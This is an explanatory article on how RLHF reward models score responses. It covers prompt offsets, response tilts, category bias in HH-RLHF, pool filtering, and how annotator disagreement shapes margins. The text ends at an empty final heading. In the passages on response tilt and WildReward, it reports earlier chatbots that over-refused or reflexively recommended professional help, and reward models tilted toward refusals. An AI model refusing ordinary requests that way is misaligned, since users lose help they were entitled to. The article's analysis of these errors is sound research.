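# Training reward models on diverse preferences to reduce bias between content categories

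## What is a reward model, and how can it favour a category of content?

A reward model, sometimes called a preference model, is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers train it on human comparisons of responses so that it gives higher scores to the ones people would prefer. They then use its scores in place of human judgments to train a chatbot. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

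Training pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores well, so errors in the reward model end up in the chatbot's behaviour. For example, reward models tend to score long answers too highly, a problem researchers have worked on a good deal. A less familiar error is category bias, a systematic difference in reward between categories of content that the quality of the responses does not justify. *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) observes that category bias "has not been as widely acknowledged" as length bias, and suggests that methods for learning diverse preferences already reduce it indirectly. How plausible this is depends on where the scores come from and which differences between scores the training data can support.

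### From comparisons to scores

Most preference data consists of pairwise choices, because choosing between two responses takes much less effort than writing an ideal one (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond the Binary*). A widely used example is HH-RLHF, the "helpful and harmless" dataset that Bai, Jones and colleagues collected at the AI company Anthropic (2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Crowdworkers talked with a language model, choosing between two possible responses at each turn before continuing the conversation.

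The two halves of the dataset come from different tasks. For the helpful half, workers asked for help with a text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmless half, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the *more harmful* response, so the other one counts as preferred in training. Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. According to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the dataset, the instructions for the helpful half mentioned quality, comprehensiveness and factual accuracy, while those for the harmless half mentioned only harm. "Better" therefore means something different in each half. Workers could also indicate how strong their preference was, but the researchers used this only to drop the weakest preferences and gave all the remaining pairs equal weight.

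The reward model itself is usually a language model with one extra layer on top, which turns the network's internal features into a single number, as Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, describe. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links these numbers to people's choices. It says that the probability of preferring response A to response B is

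P(A preferred to B | x) = exp r(x, A) / (exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. The difference in reward between the preferred and the rejected response in a pair is the margin. A margin of 0 corresponds to a coin flip, a margin of 1 to a 73% chance of preferring the first response, and a margin of 3 to about 95%.

Training adjusts the network to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

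−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

averaged over all pairs. A pair that the model orders correctly with a margin of 1 has a loss of 0.31; the same pair in the wrong order, with a margin of −1, has a loss of 1.31. The pull on the margin equals 1 − σ(margin), so pairs in the wrong order move the network a lot and pairs with a wide correct margin hardly move it. Suppose that 80 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, and all their choices are in the data. The loss is then lowest when σ(margin) = 0.8, which gives a margin of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. In principle, then, margins record how far people agree. When Bai and colleagues checked predicted probabilities against held-out choices, a model trained on helpful data alone was very well calibrated, and one trained on both halves was slightly under-confident.

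The loss depends only on the difference in reward between two responses to the *same* prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss. The comparisons therefore give no information about whether an answer about tax should score higher than an answer about poetry. Bai and colleagues accordingly describe their scores as "not directly meaningful" and look at differences instead. To compare several reward models, they first shift each model's scores so that all have the same mean.

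### How developers use the scores

In reinforcement learning, the language model in training (the "policy") writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective is the expected reward minus a penalty,

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference model),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the model it started as, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Bai and colleagues used this objective with a very small penalty weight of 0.001 and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation. They fed the reward model's score straight in as the reward, and remarked in passing that there was "no good reason" to do so apart from precedent. That is a fairly striking admission, since the Bradley-Terry model gives a meaning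 to differences between scores and none to their absolute level. Whether the level does any damage depends on the algorithm and on what it compares.

Best-of-N sampling needs no further training. The language model produces N responses to one prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Bai and colleagues used it for part of their data collection, mostly with N = 16.

### What "diverse preferences" can refer to

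A preference profile is a consistent pattern of preferences that a person or group may hold, or that researchers may infer from data. For example, one user might reliably favour short, blunt answers, while another favours long, cautious ones. (Social choice theory, the study of collective decisions such as votes, uses the same term for the full set of everyone's rankings.) A single reward model fitted to everyone's choices at once does not represent each profile separately.

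Data can reflect more than one profile in several ways, and papers do not always specify which. The simplest is to combine datasets that different people produced under different instructions. HH-RLHF is diverse in this sense because workers judged its two halves for different qualities. The workers themselves were a much less diverse group, since most of the data came from US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and at an early stage about 20 of them supplied roughly 80% of it.

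Another option is to ask several annotators about the same pair. Conventional datasets have one judgement per pair, which hides disagreement even where it is common. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Collecting many judgements per pair is expensive. Padmakumar and colleagues instead used a language model to generate ten for each pair, so the diversity in their training data is an estimate of what people would say.

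Researchers can also record annotators' characteristics, such as country, age or political outlook, and compare the resulting groups. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) caution that these labels are useful for defining a population but poorly explain why any one member holds a view, because people within a group can differ a great deal. A group label is therefore weak evidence that its members share the same preferences.

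A reward model can treat a user profile badly while treating a content category well, or the reverse. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) separately measures how well reward models agree with specific user groups and how much they favour responses associated with different groups. Only the second measurement resembles category bias.

### Offsets, margins and tilts

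"The reward model favours category A" can describe at least three different situations. It helps to write the reward as a sum:

r(x, y) = b(x) + s(x) · q(x, y) + t(x, k).

Here q is the quality of the response compared with other responses to the same prompt, s is the scale that converts quality into reward, and k is the kind of response, such as a refusal or a direct answer.

The term b(x) is the prompt offset, an amount added equally to the rewards of all responses to one prompt. For example, every answer to a cooking question, good or bad, might score three points more than a comparable answer to a question about medication. A difference in average offset between categories is a category bias if their responses are equally good.

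When the scale s(x) differs between categories, their typical margins differ too. For example, the better of two programs might usually score 3 points higher than the other, and the better of two poems only 0.5 points higher, although annotators agree equally often about both. The equal agreement matters because a well-calibrated reward model should produce smaller margins for poems if people agree less about them.

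The term t(x, k) gives rise to response tilt, a reward advantage for one kind of response over another to the same prompt. *Example: when a user asks about the safe dose of a common painkiller, a refusal scores higher than a correct and careful answer.* Something like this may have happened to Bai and colleagues, whose earlier chatbots often recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They reason that a flat refusal is probably enough to score very well on red-teaming prompts and is easy to learn. Because workers had picked the more harmful response at each turn, the data also had few examples of more sophisticated replies. They also blame the balance of training, which had put too much weight on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness, and they partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

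Taking the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt cancels b(x) but leaves the other two terms. Comparisons can therefore correct a wrong scale or an undeserved tilt if the data contains the right pairs, but no number of them can determine an offset. The offset depends instead on the network's starting weights and on how training on one prompt generalises to others. For example, a model that has learned to give low scores to harmful text might well give a low score to *any* response in a conversation that already contains some.

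### The averages on HH-RLHF

Ouyang and colleagues provide a concrete case. They trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on HH-RLHF for one pass through the data and reported its average rewards on the dataset:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin between the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | −1.39 | −2.26 | 0.87 |
| Harmless | −4.15 | −5.23 | 1.08 |

Within each half, chosen responses correctly score above rejected ones. But the average *rejected* helpful response scores 1.89 points above the average *chosen* harmless response. If two responses answered the same prompt, a gap of that size would mean an 87% chance of preferring the higher-scoring one. These responses answer different prompts, so nobody ever compared them.

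The gap is almost entirely in the level of the scores. The midpoint of the two helpful averages is about 2.9 points above the midpoint of the two harmless averages, whereas the margins differ by only 0.2, with the larger margin in the harmless half. A difference in prompt offsets would produce this pattern. The gap does not show up in accuracy, since the same kind of reward model picked the preferred response in 74.4% of helpful pairs and 73.2% of harmless ones. The table cannot be used to assess response tilt because it does not sort responses by kind.

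The gap may not be a bias. Ouyang and colleagues call it unfair and propose a change to the training loss that evens rewards out. But they count any marked difference in the distribution of rewards between categories as unfair, even if a difference in quality justifies it, and there are good reasons to think that responses in the harmless half are worse on average. Red-teaming conversations are designed to get worse, because the worker continues from the more harmful response each time. The "chosen" response is the less harmful of two, and it can still be bad. *Elephant in the Room* (2024), which cleaned up the dataset, gives the example of a chosen response that tells the user "I think you need to get a new mom." It would be a mistake for a reward model to score this as highly as a decent recipe.

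Ouyang and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that if four responses to the same prompt form two pairs, the rejected response in one pair may rightly outscore the chosen response in the other. They also call absolute rewards "generally incomparable" across different types of data, which typically come from different domains. They still want similar distributions, to avoid problems when developers use the scores. This practical argument doesn't establish how much of the 2.9 points is undeserved. The four averages aren't enough to determine that; someone would have to rate the quality of responses from both categories on a common scale.

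### The claim about diverse preferences

In the introduction to the same paper, Ouyang and colleagues write that efforts to learn diverse preferences and to combine several models into one (model ensembles) "indirectly reduce the impact of category bias". They reason that these efforts encourage "a more varied and representative set of outputs", which should offset the skew towards particular categories. They give four citations for this claim but do not test it. Their experiments compare an ordinary reward model with their own fairness-trained versions, and their chatbots with ones trained by standard preference-optimisation methods. Their reasoning also concerns a chatbot's outputs, whereas category bias is a property of rewards.

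Two of the four citations are for diverse preferences. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) train a single language model on prompts that include reward scores. A user can then set weights for, say, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the system converts these into target scores. The method uses existing reward models and rescales each one's scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. This applies the same shift and scaling to all content, so the gap between two categories stays the same relative to the spread of scores.

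The other is Padmakumar and colleagues, who do change how the reward model learns. They subtract a term m from the margin inside the loss,

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m),

where m runs from 0 when the synthetic judgements split evenly to 1 when they are unanimous. The model thus has to separate the two responses more widely where agreement is high. Prompt offsets still cancel. Ouyang and colleagues cite this paper as a source for category bias itself, which is a little puzzling, because its "categories" are types of comparison: whether a prompt has one correct answer or several, and whether the two responses are distinguishable or mere paraphrases. What it measures in each is how closely the reward model's predictions follow people's preferences, and that says little about whether one kind of content gets higher scores than another.

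The remaining two papers combine models. In *WARM*, Ramé and colleagues train several reward models on the same preference dataset, varying details such as the learning rate and the order of the data, and then average their weights. The diversity therefore comes from the training runs, not from different people's preferences. Averaging should shrink an offset that varies between runs, but not one that every run learns from the shared data. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) averages policies instead. Its algorithm takes a finished reward model as an input and never alters it, so all the policies it merges have trained on the same scores, including any category bias in them.

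## When does a difference in reward between categories do harm?

A difference in reward between categories can do harm when a developer compares scores for responses to different prompts, because the difference can then decide the outcome. It has no effect when the responses are to the same prompt, as they are in most uses of a reward model.

### Why comparisons leave the level open

Take any reward function r and any function c that depends on the prompt alone, and define r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l to the same prompt,

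r′(x, y_w) − r′(x, y_l) = r(x, y_w) + c(x) − r(x, y_l) − c(x) = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l).

The Bradley-Terry loss depends on the rewards only through this difference, so r and r′ have the same loss on every pair and therefore on every dataset of such pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives this result for any c, even one that assigns a different random number to each prompt.

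Collecting comparisons from more varied people does not help, because the offset c(x) cancels out of each annotator's choices. A method that learns diverse preferences only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt can therefore affect offsets only indirectly, through how the network generalises.

In trained networks, though, the offsets are far from random. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from each of five language models and averaged the rewards for each prompt. They predicted these averages from the prompt alone, using a linear model on a standard text embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning). For one of their three reward models, the predictions explained 46% to 59% of the variance on held-out prompts, depending on which language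 model wrote the responses. They find this somewhat surprising, since the theory allows unpredictable offsets. They tentatively suggest that training on many prompts with only a few responses each, as in preference datasets, may push the network towards a single scale for all prompts. A prompt's average reward also depends on how well the language model answers it, so the experiment can't separate an undeserved offset from a real difference in quality.

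### A worked example

Suppose one user asks how to stop rice from sticking and another asks about the safe dose of a common painkiller. A reward model scores three responses to each prompt. The table shows the scores before and after someone adds 2 to every score for the cooking prompt.

| Response | Reward | Advantage | Reward after the shift | Advantage after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking: clear and complete | 2.0 | +1 | 4.0 | +1 |
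| Cooking: correct but vague | 1.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Cooking: wrong | 0.0 | −1 | 2.0 | −1 |
| Medication: correct and careful | 1.5 | +1 | 1.5 | +1 |
| Medication: refusal | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Medication: wrong dose | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |

The best response to each prompt stays the same, so best-of-N sampling is unaffected. The "advantage" columns show the group-relative advantage, which is a response's reward minus the mean reward of the responses to the same prompt. Some reinforcement learning algorithms use it to set how strongly they push the policy towards or away from each response. Adding 2 to the cooking rewards also raises their mean by 2, from 1 to 3, so the advantages do not change.

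The same holds more generally for the usual training objective, expected reward minus a penalty. An offset changes the expected reward by the average of c(x) over the prompts. The policy doesn't affect which prompts it gets, so this change is the same for every policy, and the best achievable policy stays the same. An offset can still make training noisier if the algorithm has no good estimate of each prompt's typical reward to subtract.

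Suppose a developer pools all six responses and keeps the top half as training data for another model. Before the shift, the top half contains the clear cooking answer (2.0), the careful medication answer (1.5) and the vague cooking answer (1.0). After the shift, the reward model's accuracy on pairs is unchanged, but the top half contains all three cooking answers. The wrong cooking answer, now at 2.0, replaces the careful medication answer, so the new dataset contains nothing about medication.

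If a response tilt instead adds the same 2 points to the original reward of the refusal only, the refusal scores 2.5 and becomes the highest-scoring response to the medication prompt. The prompt's mean rises from 0.5 to about 1.17, so the refusal's advantage rises from 0 to +1.33 and the careful answer's falls from +1 to +0.33. A policy trained on these rewards will learn to refuse. But comparisons can reveal this error, because the predicted probability that people prefer the careful answer to the refusal drops from 73% to 27%.

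Surprisingly few examples can correct a reward model's tilt. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) trained reward models on the satisfaction that users expressed in real chatbot conversations. Some users complained when a chatbot had rightly refused a sensitive request, and these complaints initially counted against the refusal. A language model found and corrected about 572 such cases in a dataset of roughly 186,000, or about 0.3% of the data. In test pairs where refusing was right, the correction raised the accuracy of the smaller of the two reward models from 28.5% to 90.4%. On ordinary prompts, where the helpful answer was right, it lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 72.0%. The correction had moved the model most of the way from a tilt against refusals to a tilt in favor of them.

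### How an offset can become a tilt

The example treats offsets and tilts as separate, but a network may not learn them separately. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model reads the prompt and the response as one sequence. Suppose every training response to a request for an academic paper is an academic paper. The network could then attach a bonus to the request, to the academic format, or to the two together. The loss is the same in each case, because both responses in every pair receive the bonus.

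A difference in reward between categories can do harm once a policy starts to explore. If the policy writes in an academic style for a user who wanted a short brief, the response still gets any bonus attached to that format and may outscore a proper brief. An offset that looked harmless in the training data can then push the policy toward the wrong format.

To test this, Wang and colleagues built a dataset of 50,000 prompt-response pairs in which each prompt asked for one of 20 formats. An ordinary reward model trained on it gave very high scores to technology articles. When a prompt asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, the model scored a technology article at −3.01 and an actual advertisement at −3.15. The advertisement should have scored higher, but the gap of 0.14 corresponds to only a 53% preference for the article. On another prompt, which asked for a journal entry about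 stargazing, the model ranked the technology article last of five responses. The mechanism seems real, but how often it changes a ranking remains unclear. The risk applies to categories whose responses share features that a policy could copy into answers to other prompts.

### Selecting responses from a pool

Developers pool responses across prompts when, for instance, they filter a large dataset by reward before training on it. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested how well reward models filter such pools. They kept a fixed fraction of each pool, chosen by score, and used external labels to measure the quality of the kept responses. They reported accuracy within prompts separately.

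The main test used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which human annotators rated the helpfulness of responses from 0 to 4. Each prompt had four responses, and the protocol kept the top 30%, or 454 responses. Six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on pairwise preferences and three on ratings, scored the pool.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then removed the differences in reward level between prompts. For each prompt, they generated twelve extra responses with two small language models, averaged their rewards, and subtracted this average from the scores of the four rated responses. This "centering" preserves every ranking within a prompt. If the differences were only noise, or mostly undeserved favouritism, centering should have improved the selection.

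Centering made the selection worse for all six reward models. The average rating of the kept responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Before centering, the selected responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection and 3.73 for selection by human ratings, so the largest losses erased most of the gain over random selection. The largest loss, 0.33 points, was for a reward model trained on pairwise preferences. Centering replaced half of that model's selection, removing responses with an average rating of 3.31 and adding responses with an average rating of 2.65. Centering shifted the selection from prompts with generally good responses to prompts with worse ones.

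The three reward models trained on pairwise preferences lost 0.15 to 0.33 points, at least as much as most of those trained on ratings. Their offsets apparently carried some information about absolute quality, even though a pairwise loss doesn't require this, perhaps because of the shared scale that Hasanaliyev and colleagues suspect.

The result mostly held on two other tasks. On a test of whether responses followed explicit instructions, centering lowered the pass rate of kept responses by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six reward models. On news summarization, centering led the kept summaries to cover less of the important content for five of the six models, though the confidence interval excluded zero for only four.

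A second experiment taught reward models the right level directly. For n responses to one prompt, let h_j be the rating of response j, r_j its reward, and e_j = r_j − h_j the error. The average squared error splits into two parts:

(1/n) Σ e_j² = (1/n) Σ (e_j − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²,

where a bar marks the mean over the prompt's responses. The first part concerns only differences within the prompt, and an offset leaves it unchanged. The second penalises any gap between the mean reward and the mean rating, which is exactly the information that pairwise comparisons lack.

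Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of the same small reward models on 5,239 prompts. One version used both parts of the loss, another dropped the second part, which uses the mean ratings of prompts, and a third kept that part but shuffled the means between prompts. They used each version to select the top 30% of responses to 1,123 new prompts. At 1.7 billion parameters, the version with correct means selected responses rated 0.118 points higher than the version without means, and 0.111 points higher than the shuffled version. At 0.6 billion parameters, the gains were 0.095 and 0.122. All four gains were positive for each of the five random seeds.

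The version without means was still the best at ordering responses *within* prompts, with 76.1% accuracy against 75.3% for the correct-means version at the larger size. A developer who chose between them using a standard pairwise benchmark would pick the one that is worse for filtering data.

### Which differences are deserved?

These results are a problem for the idea that categories should receive equal rewards, because equalising the scores can discard real information about quality. The gap between the two halves of HH-RLHF may partly reflect a real difference in quality, and anyone who proposes equalising rewards has to answer this objection.

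However, raw offsets may still be wrong. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also measured the share of variation in scores that lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. On HelpSteer, this share was 26% for the human ratings and 45% to 65% for the 18 reward models and AI judges they tested. On HelpSteer2, a successor dataset with different responses and a different rating procedure, it was about zero for the human ratings and 34% to 64% for the six main reward models. The rating procedure may account for some of the difference, and one person's rating is a noisy measure of quality, but the reward models still seem to separate prompts more than people do.

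One comparison comes close to measuring category bias directly. The researchers split the single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts into a longer and a shorter half. Human ratings of the responses hardly differed between the halves, but all 17 released models they checked gave lower average scores to responses to the longer prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. For 10 of the 17, the gap exceeded the human gap by more than chance would explain. When the researchers split the prompts by topic in two different ways, average scores changed by less than 0.15 standard deviations. Prompt length therefore mattered more than topic on this small set. Results may differ for refusals and red-teaming, where HH-RLHF shows its large gap.

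An offset can therefore be informative and still be too large. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used held-out prompts to choose how much of each prompt's average reward to subtract, and the chosen amount was zero in almost every case. Even a compromise, such as subtracting half the average, rarely helped. Part of the offsets may still be undeserved, but a prompt's average reward does not isolate that part.

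Using one fixed score threshold for several sources of data is also a problem, because a developer could end up with far more of one source than intended. A threshold that kept 30% of responses to one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26% to 35% of responses to the other half, but it kept 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2 responses for five of the six reward models.

It is unclear how much these differences in reward affect a finished chatbot. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned one copy of a small language model on data filtered by raw scores and another on data filtered by centered scores. The two datasets were quite different, yet AI judges had no clear preference between the resulting models. Neither model clearly beat the original, so the fine-tuning was probably too weak to reveal a difference.

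### Comparing responses to different prompts

Comparisons within prompts can't determine offsets, so one remedy is to compare responses *across* prompts. Adding c(x) to the rewards changes the difference in reward between response y₁ to prompt x₁ and response y₂ to prompt x₂ by c(x₁) − c(x₂), so the offsets no longer cancel. In the worked example, the original rewards imply an 18% chance that someone prefers the wrong cooking answer to the careful medication answer, and the shift of 2 points raises that chance to 62%. Annotators who saw these two answers side by side could expose the error. With enough comparisons to link all the prompts, only a constant shared by every reward would remain undetermined, and it doesn't affect any ranking.

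Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argued that the theory does not require the two responses in a comparison to answer the same prompt. They wanted more reliable labels. Annotators make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, as responses from the same language model to the same prompt often are. In one of their calculations, annotators label 67.5% of such pairs correctly, and 77.8% if the variance in quality is four times as large. Pairs from different prompts differ more in quality on average, so under fairly broad assumptions their labels are more reliable.

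In experiments with six language models on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, reward models trained on 40,000 cross-prompt comparisons outperformed those trained on 40,000 same-prompt comparisons. The gain was greatest when the responses to each prompt were nearly equal in quality. It largely disappeared when the researchers paired the best and worst of ten responses.

These experiments do not show that cross-prompt comparisons correct offsets. Sun and colleagues judged each reward model by the response it picked from 500 candidates for the same prompt, and an offset can't affect that choice. Their annotator was also another, "golden" reward model. It can always rank a recipe against medical advice by comparing two scores, whereas people might find that comparison much harder or disagree about what it means. If the golden model was trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, as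 most reward models are, no human judgements determined how its scores compare across prompts, and a reward model trained on its labels could inherit its category bias.

The follow-up paper, *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025), leaves this gap open. It compared eight ways of choosing which pairs to label and found that cross-prompt pairs made labelling more efficient in most cases. But the labels again came from golden reward models, and the tests again ranked responses within prompts.

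*WildReward* replaces comparisons with user feedback on single responses, which provides an absolute level. Peng and colleagues tested their reward models on 948 responses from different conversations, measuring how often a response that satisfied its user outscored one that did not. Their models did significantly better than several trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. For a fixed amount of data, feedback from ten times as many users also produced a better reward model, but they measured this by accuracy within prompts, so it is not evidence that a more diverse group of users improves the offsets.

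The 948 test cases came from the same collection of conversations as the training data and were labelled by a similar procedure, which favours Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's reward models. On HelpSteer, the larger one selected responses with an average rating of 3.24, no better than the conventional reward models' 3.20 to 3.33. The evidence for using explicit ratings is stronger so far. In a further experiment, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the ratings of individual responses in HelpSteer2 preference pairs, and a Bradley-Terry model on the same pairs. The model trained on ratings selected HelpSteer responses rated 0.18 points higher than the Bradley-Terry model's. The two were about equally accurate when comparing responses to the same prompt (68.1% and 66.8%).

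## Does a reward model notice when people disagree?

In principle it should, because the Bradley-Terry loss ties the margin between two responses to the share of people who prefer one of them. If a share p of annotators prefer response A to response B, the average loss on that pair is

−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(m)),

where m is the margin. The derivative is σ(m) − p, so the loss is lowest at m = log(p/(1 − p)). The ideal margin is about 2.94 if 95% of people prefer A, 1.10 if 75% do, and 0.20 if 55% do.

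Categories with more disagreement should therefore have smaller margins, which count as a bias only when they are smaller than the level of agreement warrants. Checking for this bias requires calculating the ideal margin for each pair, because a category's average agreement can give the wrong figure. For example, if half the pairs in a category split 95 to 5 and the other half 55 to 45, the average agreement of 75% implies a margin of 1.10, but the ideal margins for the individual pairs average 1.57.

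A reward model can learn typical rates of agreement from many similar pairs, even if each pair has only one judgement. But when a dataset has several judgements per pair, developers often keep only the majority vote, so a three-to-one split looks unanimous. The agreement rate is then p = 1, and no finite gap between the two scores minimises the loss, so training keeps pushing them apart.

Bai and colleagues found that their helpfulness model was well calibrated, but good calibration doesn't show that a model detects disagreement either. Suppose people split 95 to 5 on half of all pairs and 55 to 45 on the other half. A model that gives the more popular response a 75% chance in every pair is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish the divided pairs from the others.

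Even an ideal margin can be near zero either because everyone finds the choice hard or because two camps hold firm, opposite preferences. Asking annotators the same question again can separate these cases. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that persistent disagreement is what makes two annotators contradict each other more often than one annotator contradicts their own earlier answer.

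### What a model learns from people who differ

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when a reward model pools choices that depend on "hidden context", which is any information that affects an annotator's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as the annotator's income or the instructions they were following. They proved that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that, here, scores each response by the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives.

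Their example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The utilities in this table are invented for illustration:

| Response | High-income students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Average utility | Share who prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
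| Mentions the grant | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Leaves it out | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% |

Mentioning the grant has the higher average utility, but the reward model learns a margin of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, in favour of leaving it out.

A better algorithm could not fix this using the same data. If the grant information were worth 2 to low-income students instead of 10, its average utility would be 0.4 and leaving it out would be better on average, but every student would still make the same choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility.

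With only two responses, the Borda count is just a majority vote. With more, it also depends on which other responses are being compared. Suppose we add four vague responses. High-income students like them less than either of the original two, and low-income students rank them between the two. The response without the grant now beats each alternative 80% of the time, for a Borda count of 0.80. The response with the grant beats the one without it 20% of the time and the vague responses every time, for an average of 0.84. The response with the grant now ranks higher, even though no student's preference between the original two has changed.

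The Borda count isn't always a bad rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, it ranks responses in the same order as average utility if hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every response. The two rankings can differ when a few people have very strong preferences. The Borda count depends on how highly each person ranks a response among the alternatives, so it gives less weight to extreme utilities. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, describes this as favouring "breadth of acceptability" over depth of support. That is bad for the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

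In chatbot data, people normally compare responses to the same prompt. Pooling different people's preferences can therefore bias a reward model against some kinds of response, such as those that mention the grant, but it doesn't determine how high the model's scores for one prompt are overall compared with its scores for another.

### How often annotators disagree, and why

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on real disagreement. The researchers obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets that had previously been public only in aggregated form. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four of 189 annotators, who could call one response slightly or significantly better or declare a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs and roughly 1,000 annotators. Three to five people rated each response on a five-point scale, and the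 researchers counted a one-point difference between two responses as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless all the judgements were ties or slight preferences. Preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who found it *significantly* better. Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, was 0.268 on MultiPref and 0.389 on HelpSteer2. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, so both values are low.

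Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten types. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification: both responses fit a reasonable reading of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
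| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity: how much expertise the response assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the chatbot is capable of | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, including made-up facts | 14% | 24% |

Individual taste and unclear prompts contribute much more to disagreement than mistakes do. Zhang and colleagues estimate that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influence over 75% of disagreements. This estimate is rough, because the samples were small and the researchers' own labels agreed only moderately (kappa of about 0.6).

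The causes of disagreement also depend on the content. Disagreements about safety and how to refuse were common in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data, but absent from the HelpSteer2 sample. Disagreements about taste tend to come from creative writing. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often people disagree about each topic, so their figures don't give a target margin for poems or medical questions.

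How much people disagree also depends on which quality they are judging. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed MultiPref in *Diffusion Reward Models* and found that annotators took opposite sides on 43% of pairs when judging helpfulness. For harmlessness, annotators gave fully consistent judgements on 87% of pairs. This may be partly because many pairs contain nothing harmful and everyone calls them a tie.

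### Scores on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models from Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter language model, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. One group learned from majority labels and another from every individual label. They compared how strongly each model favoured one response over the other on agreed pairs, agreed ties and diverging pairs.

On both datasets, the models separated diverging pairs about as decisively as agreed ones. In HelpSteer2, for instance, a model trained to predict the annotators' combined ratings scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on agreed pairs and 1.22 points apart on diverging pairs. A smaller gap on diverging pairs is desirable, but the gap was larger, at 1.34, on the most divided pairs, where each response had a significant preference in its favour. On agreed ties, it was 0.86.

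Using every label instead of the majority vote made the Bradley-Terry models less confident on all kinds of pairs, including those on which people agreed. On MultiPref, the average predicted probability for the favoured response fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs, a drop in margin from about 1.3 to 0.7. On agreed ties, it fell from 0.66 to 0.58.

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) likewise found smaller margins when they replaced majority votes with "soft labels", the fraction of annotators who preferred each response. A Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only through a smaller margin. Smaller margins are therefore expected in theory, but they help identify divided pairs only if they shrink more on those pairs than on the rest.

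### Predicting a distribution of scores

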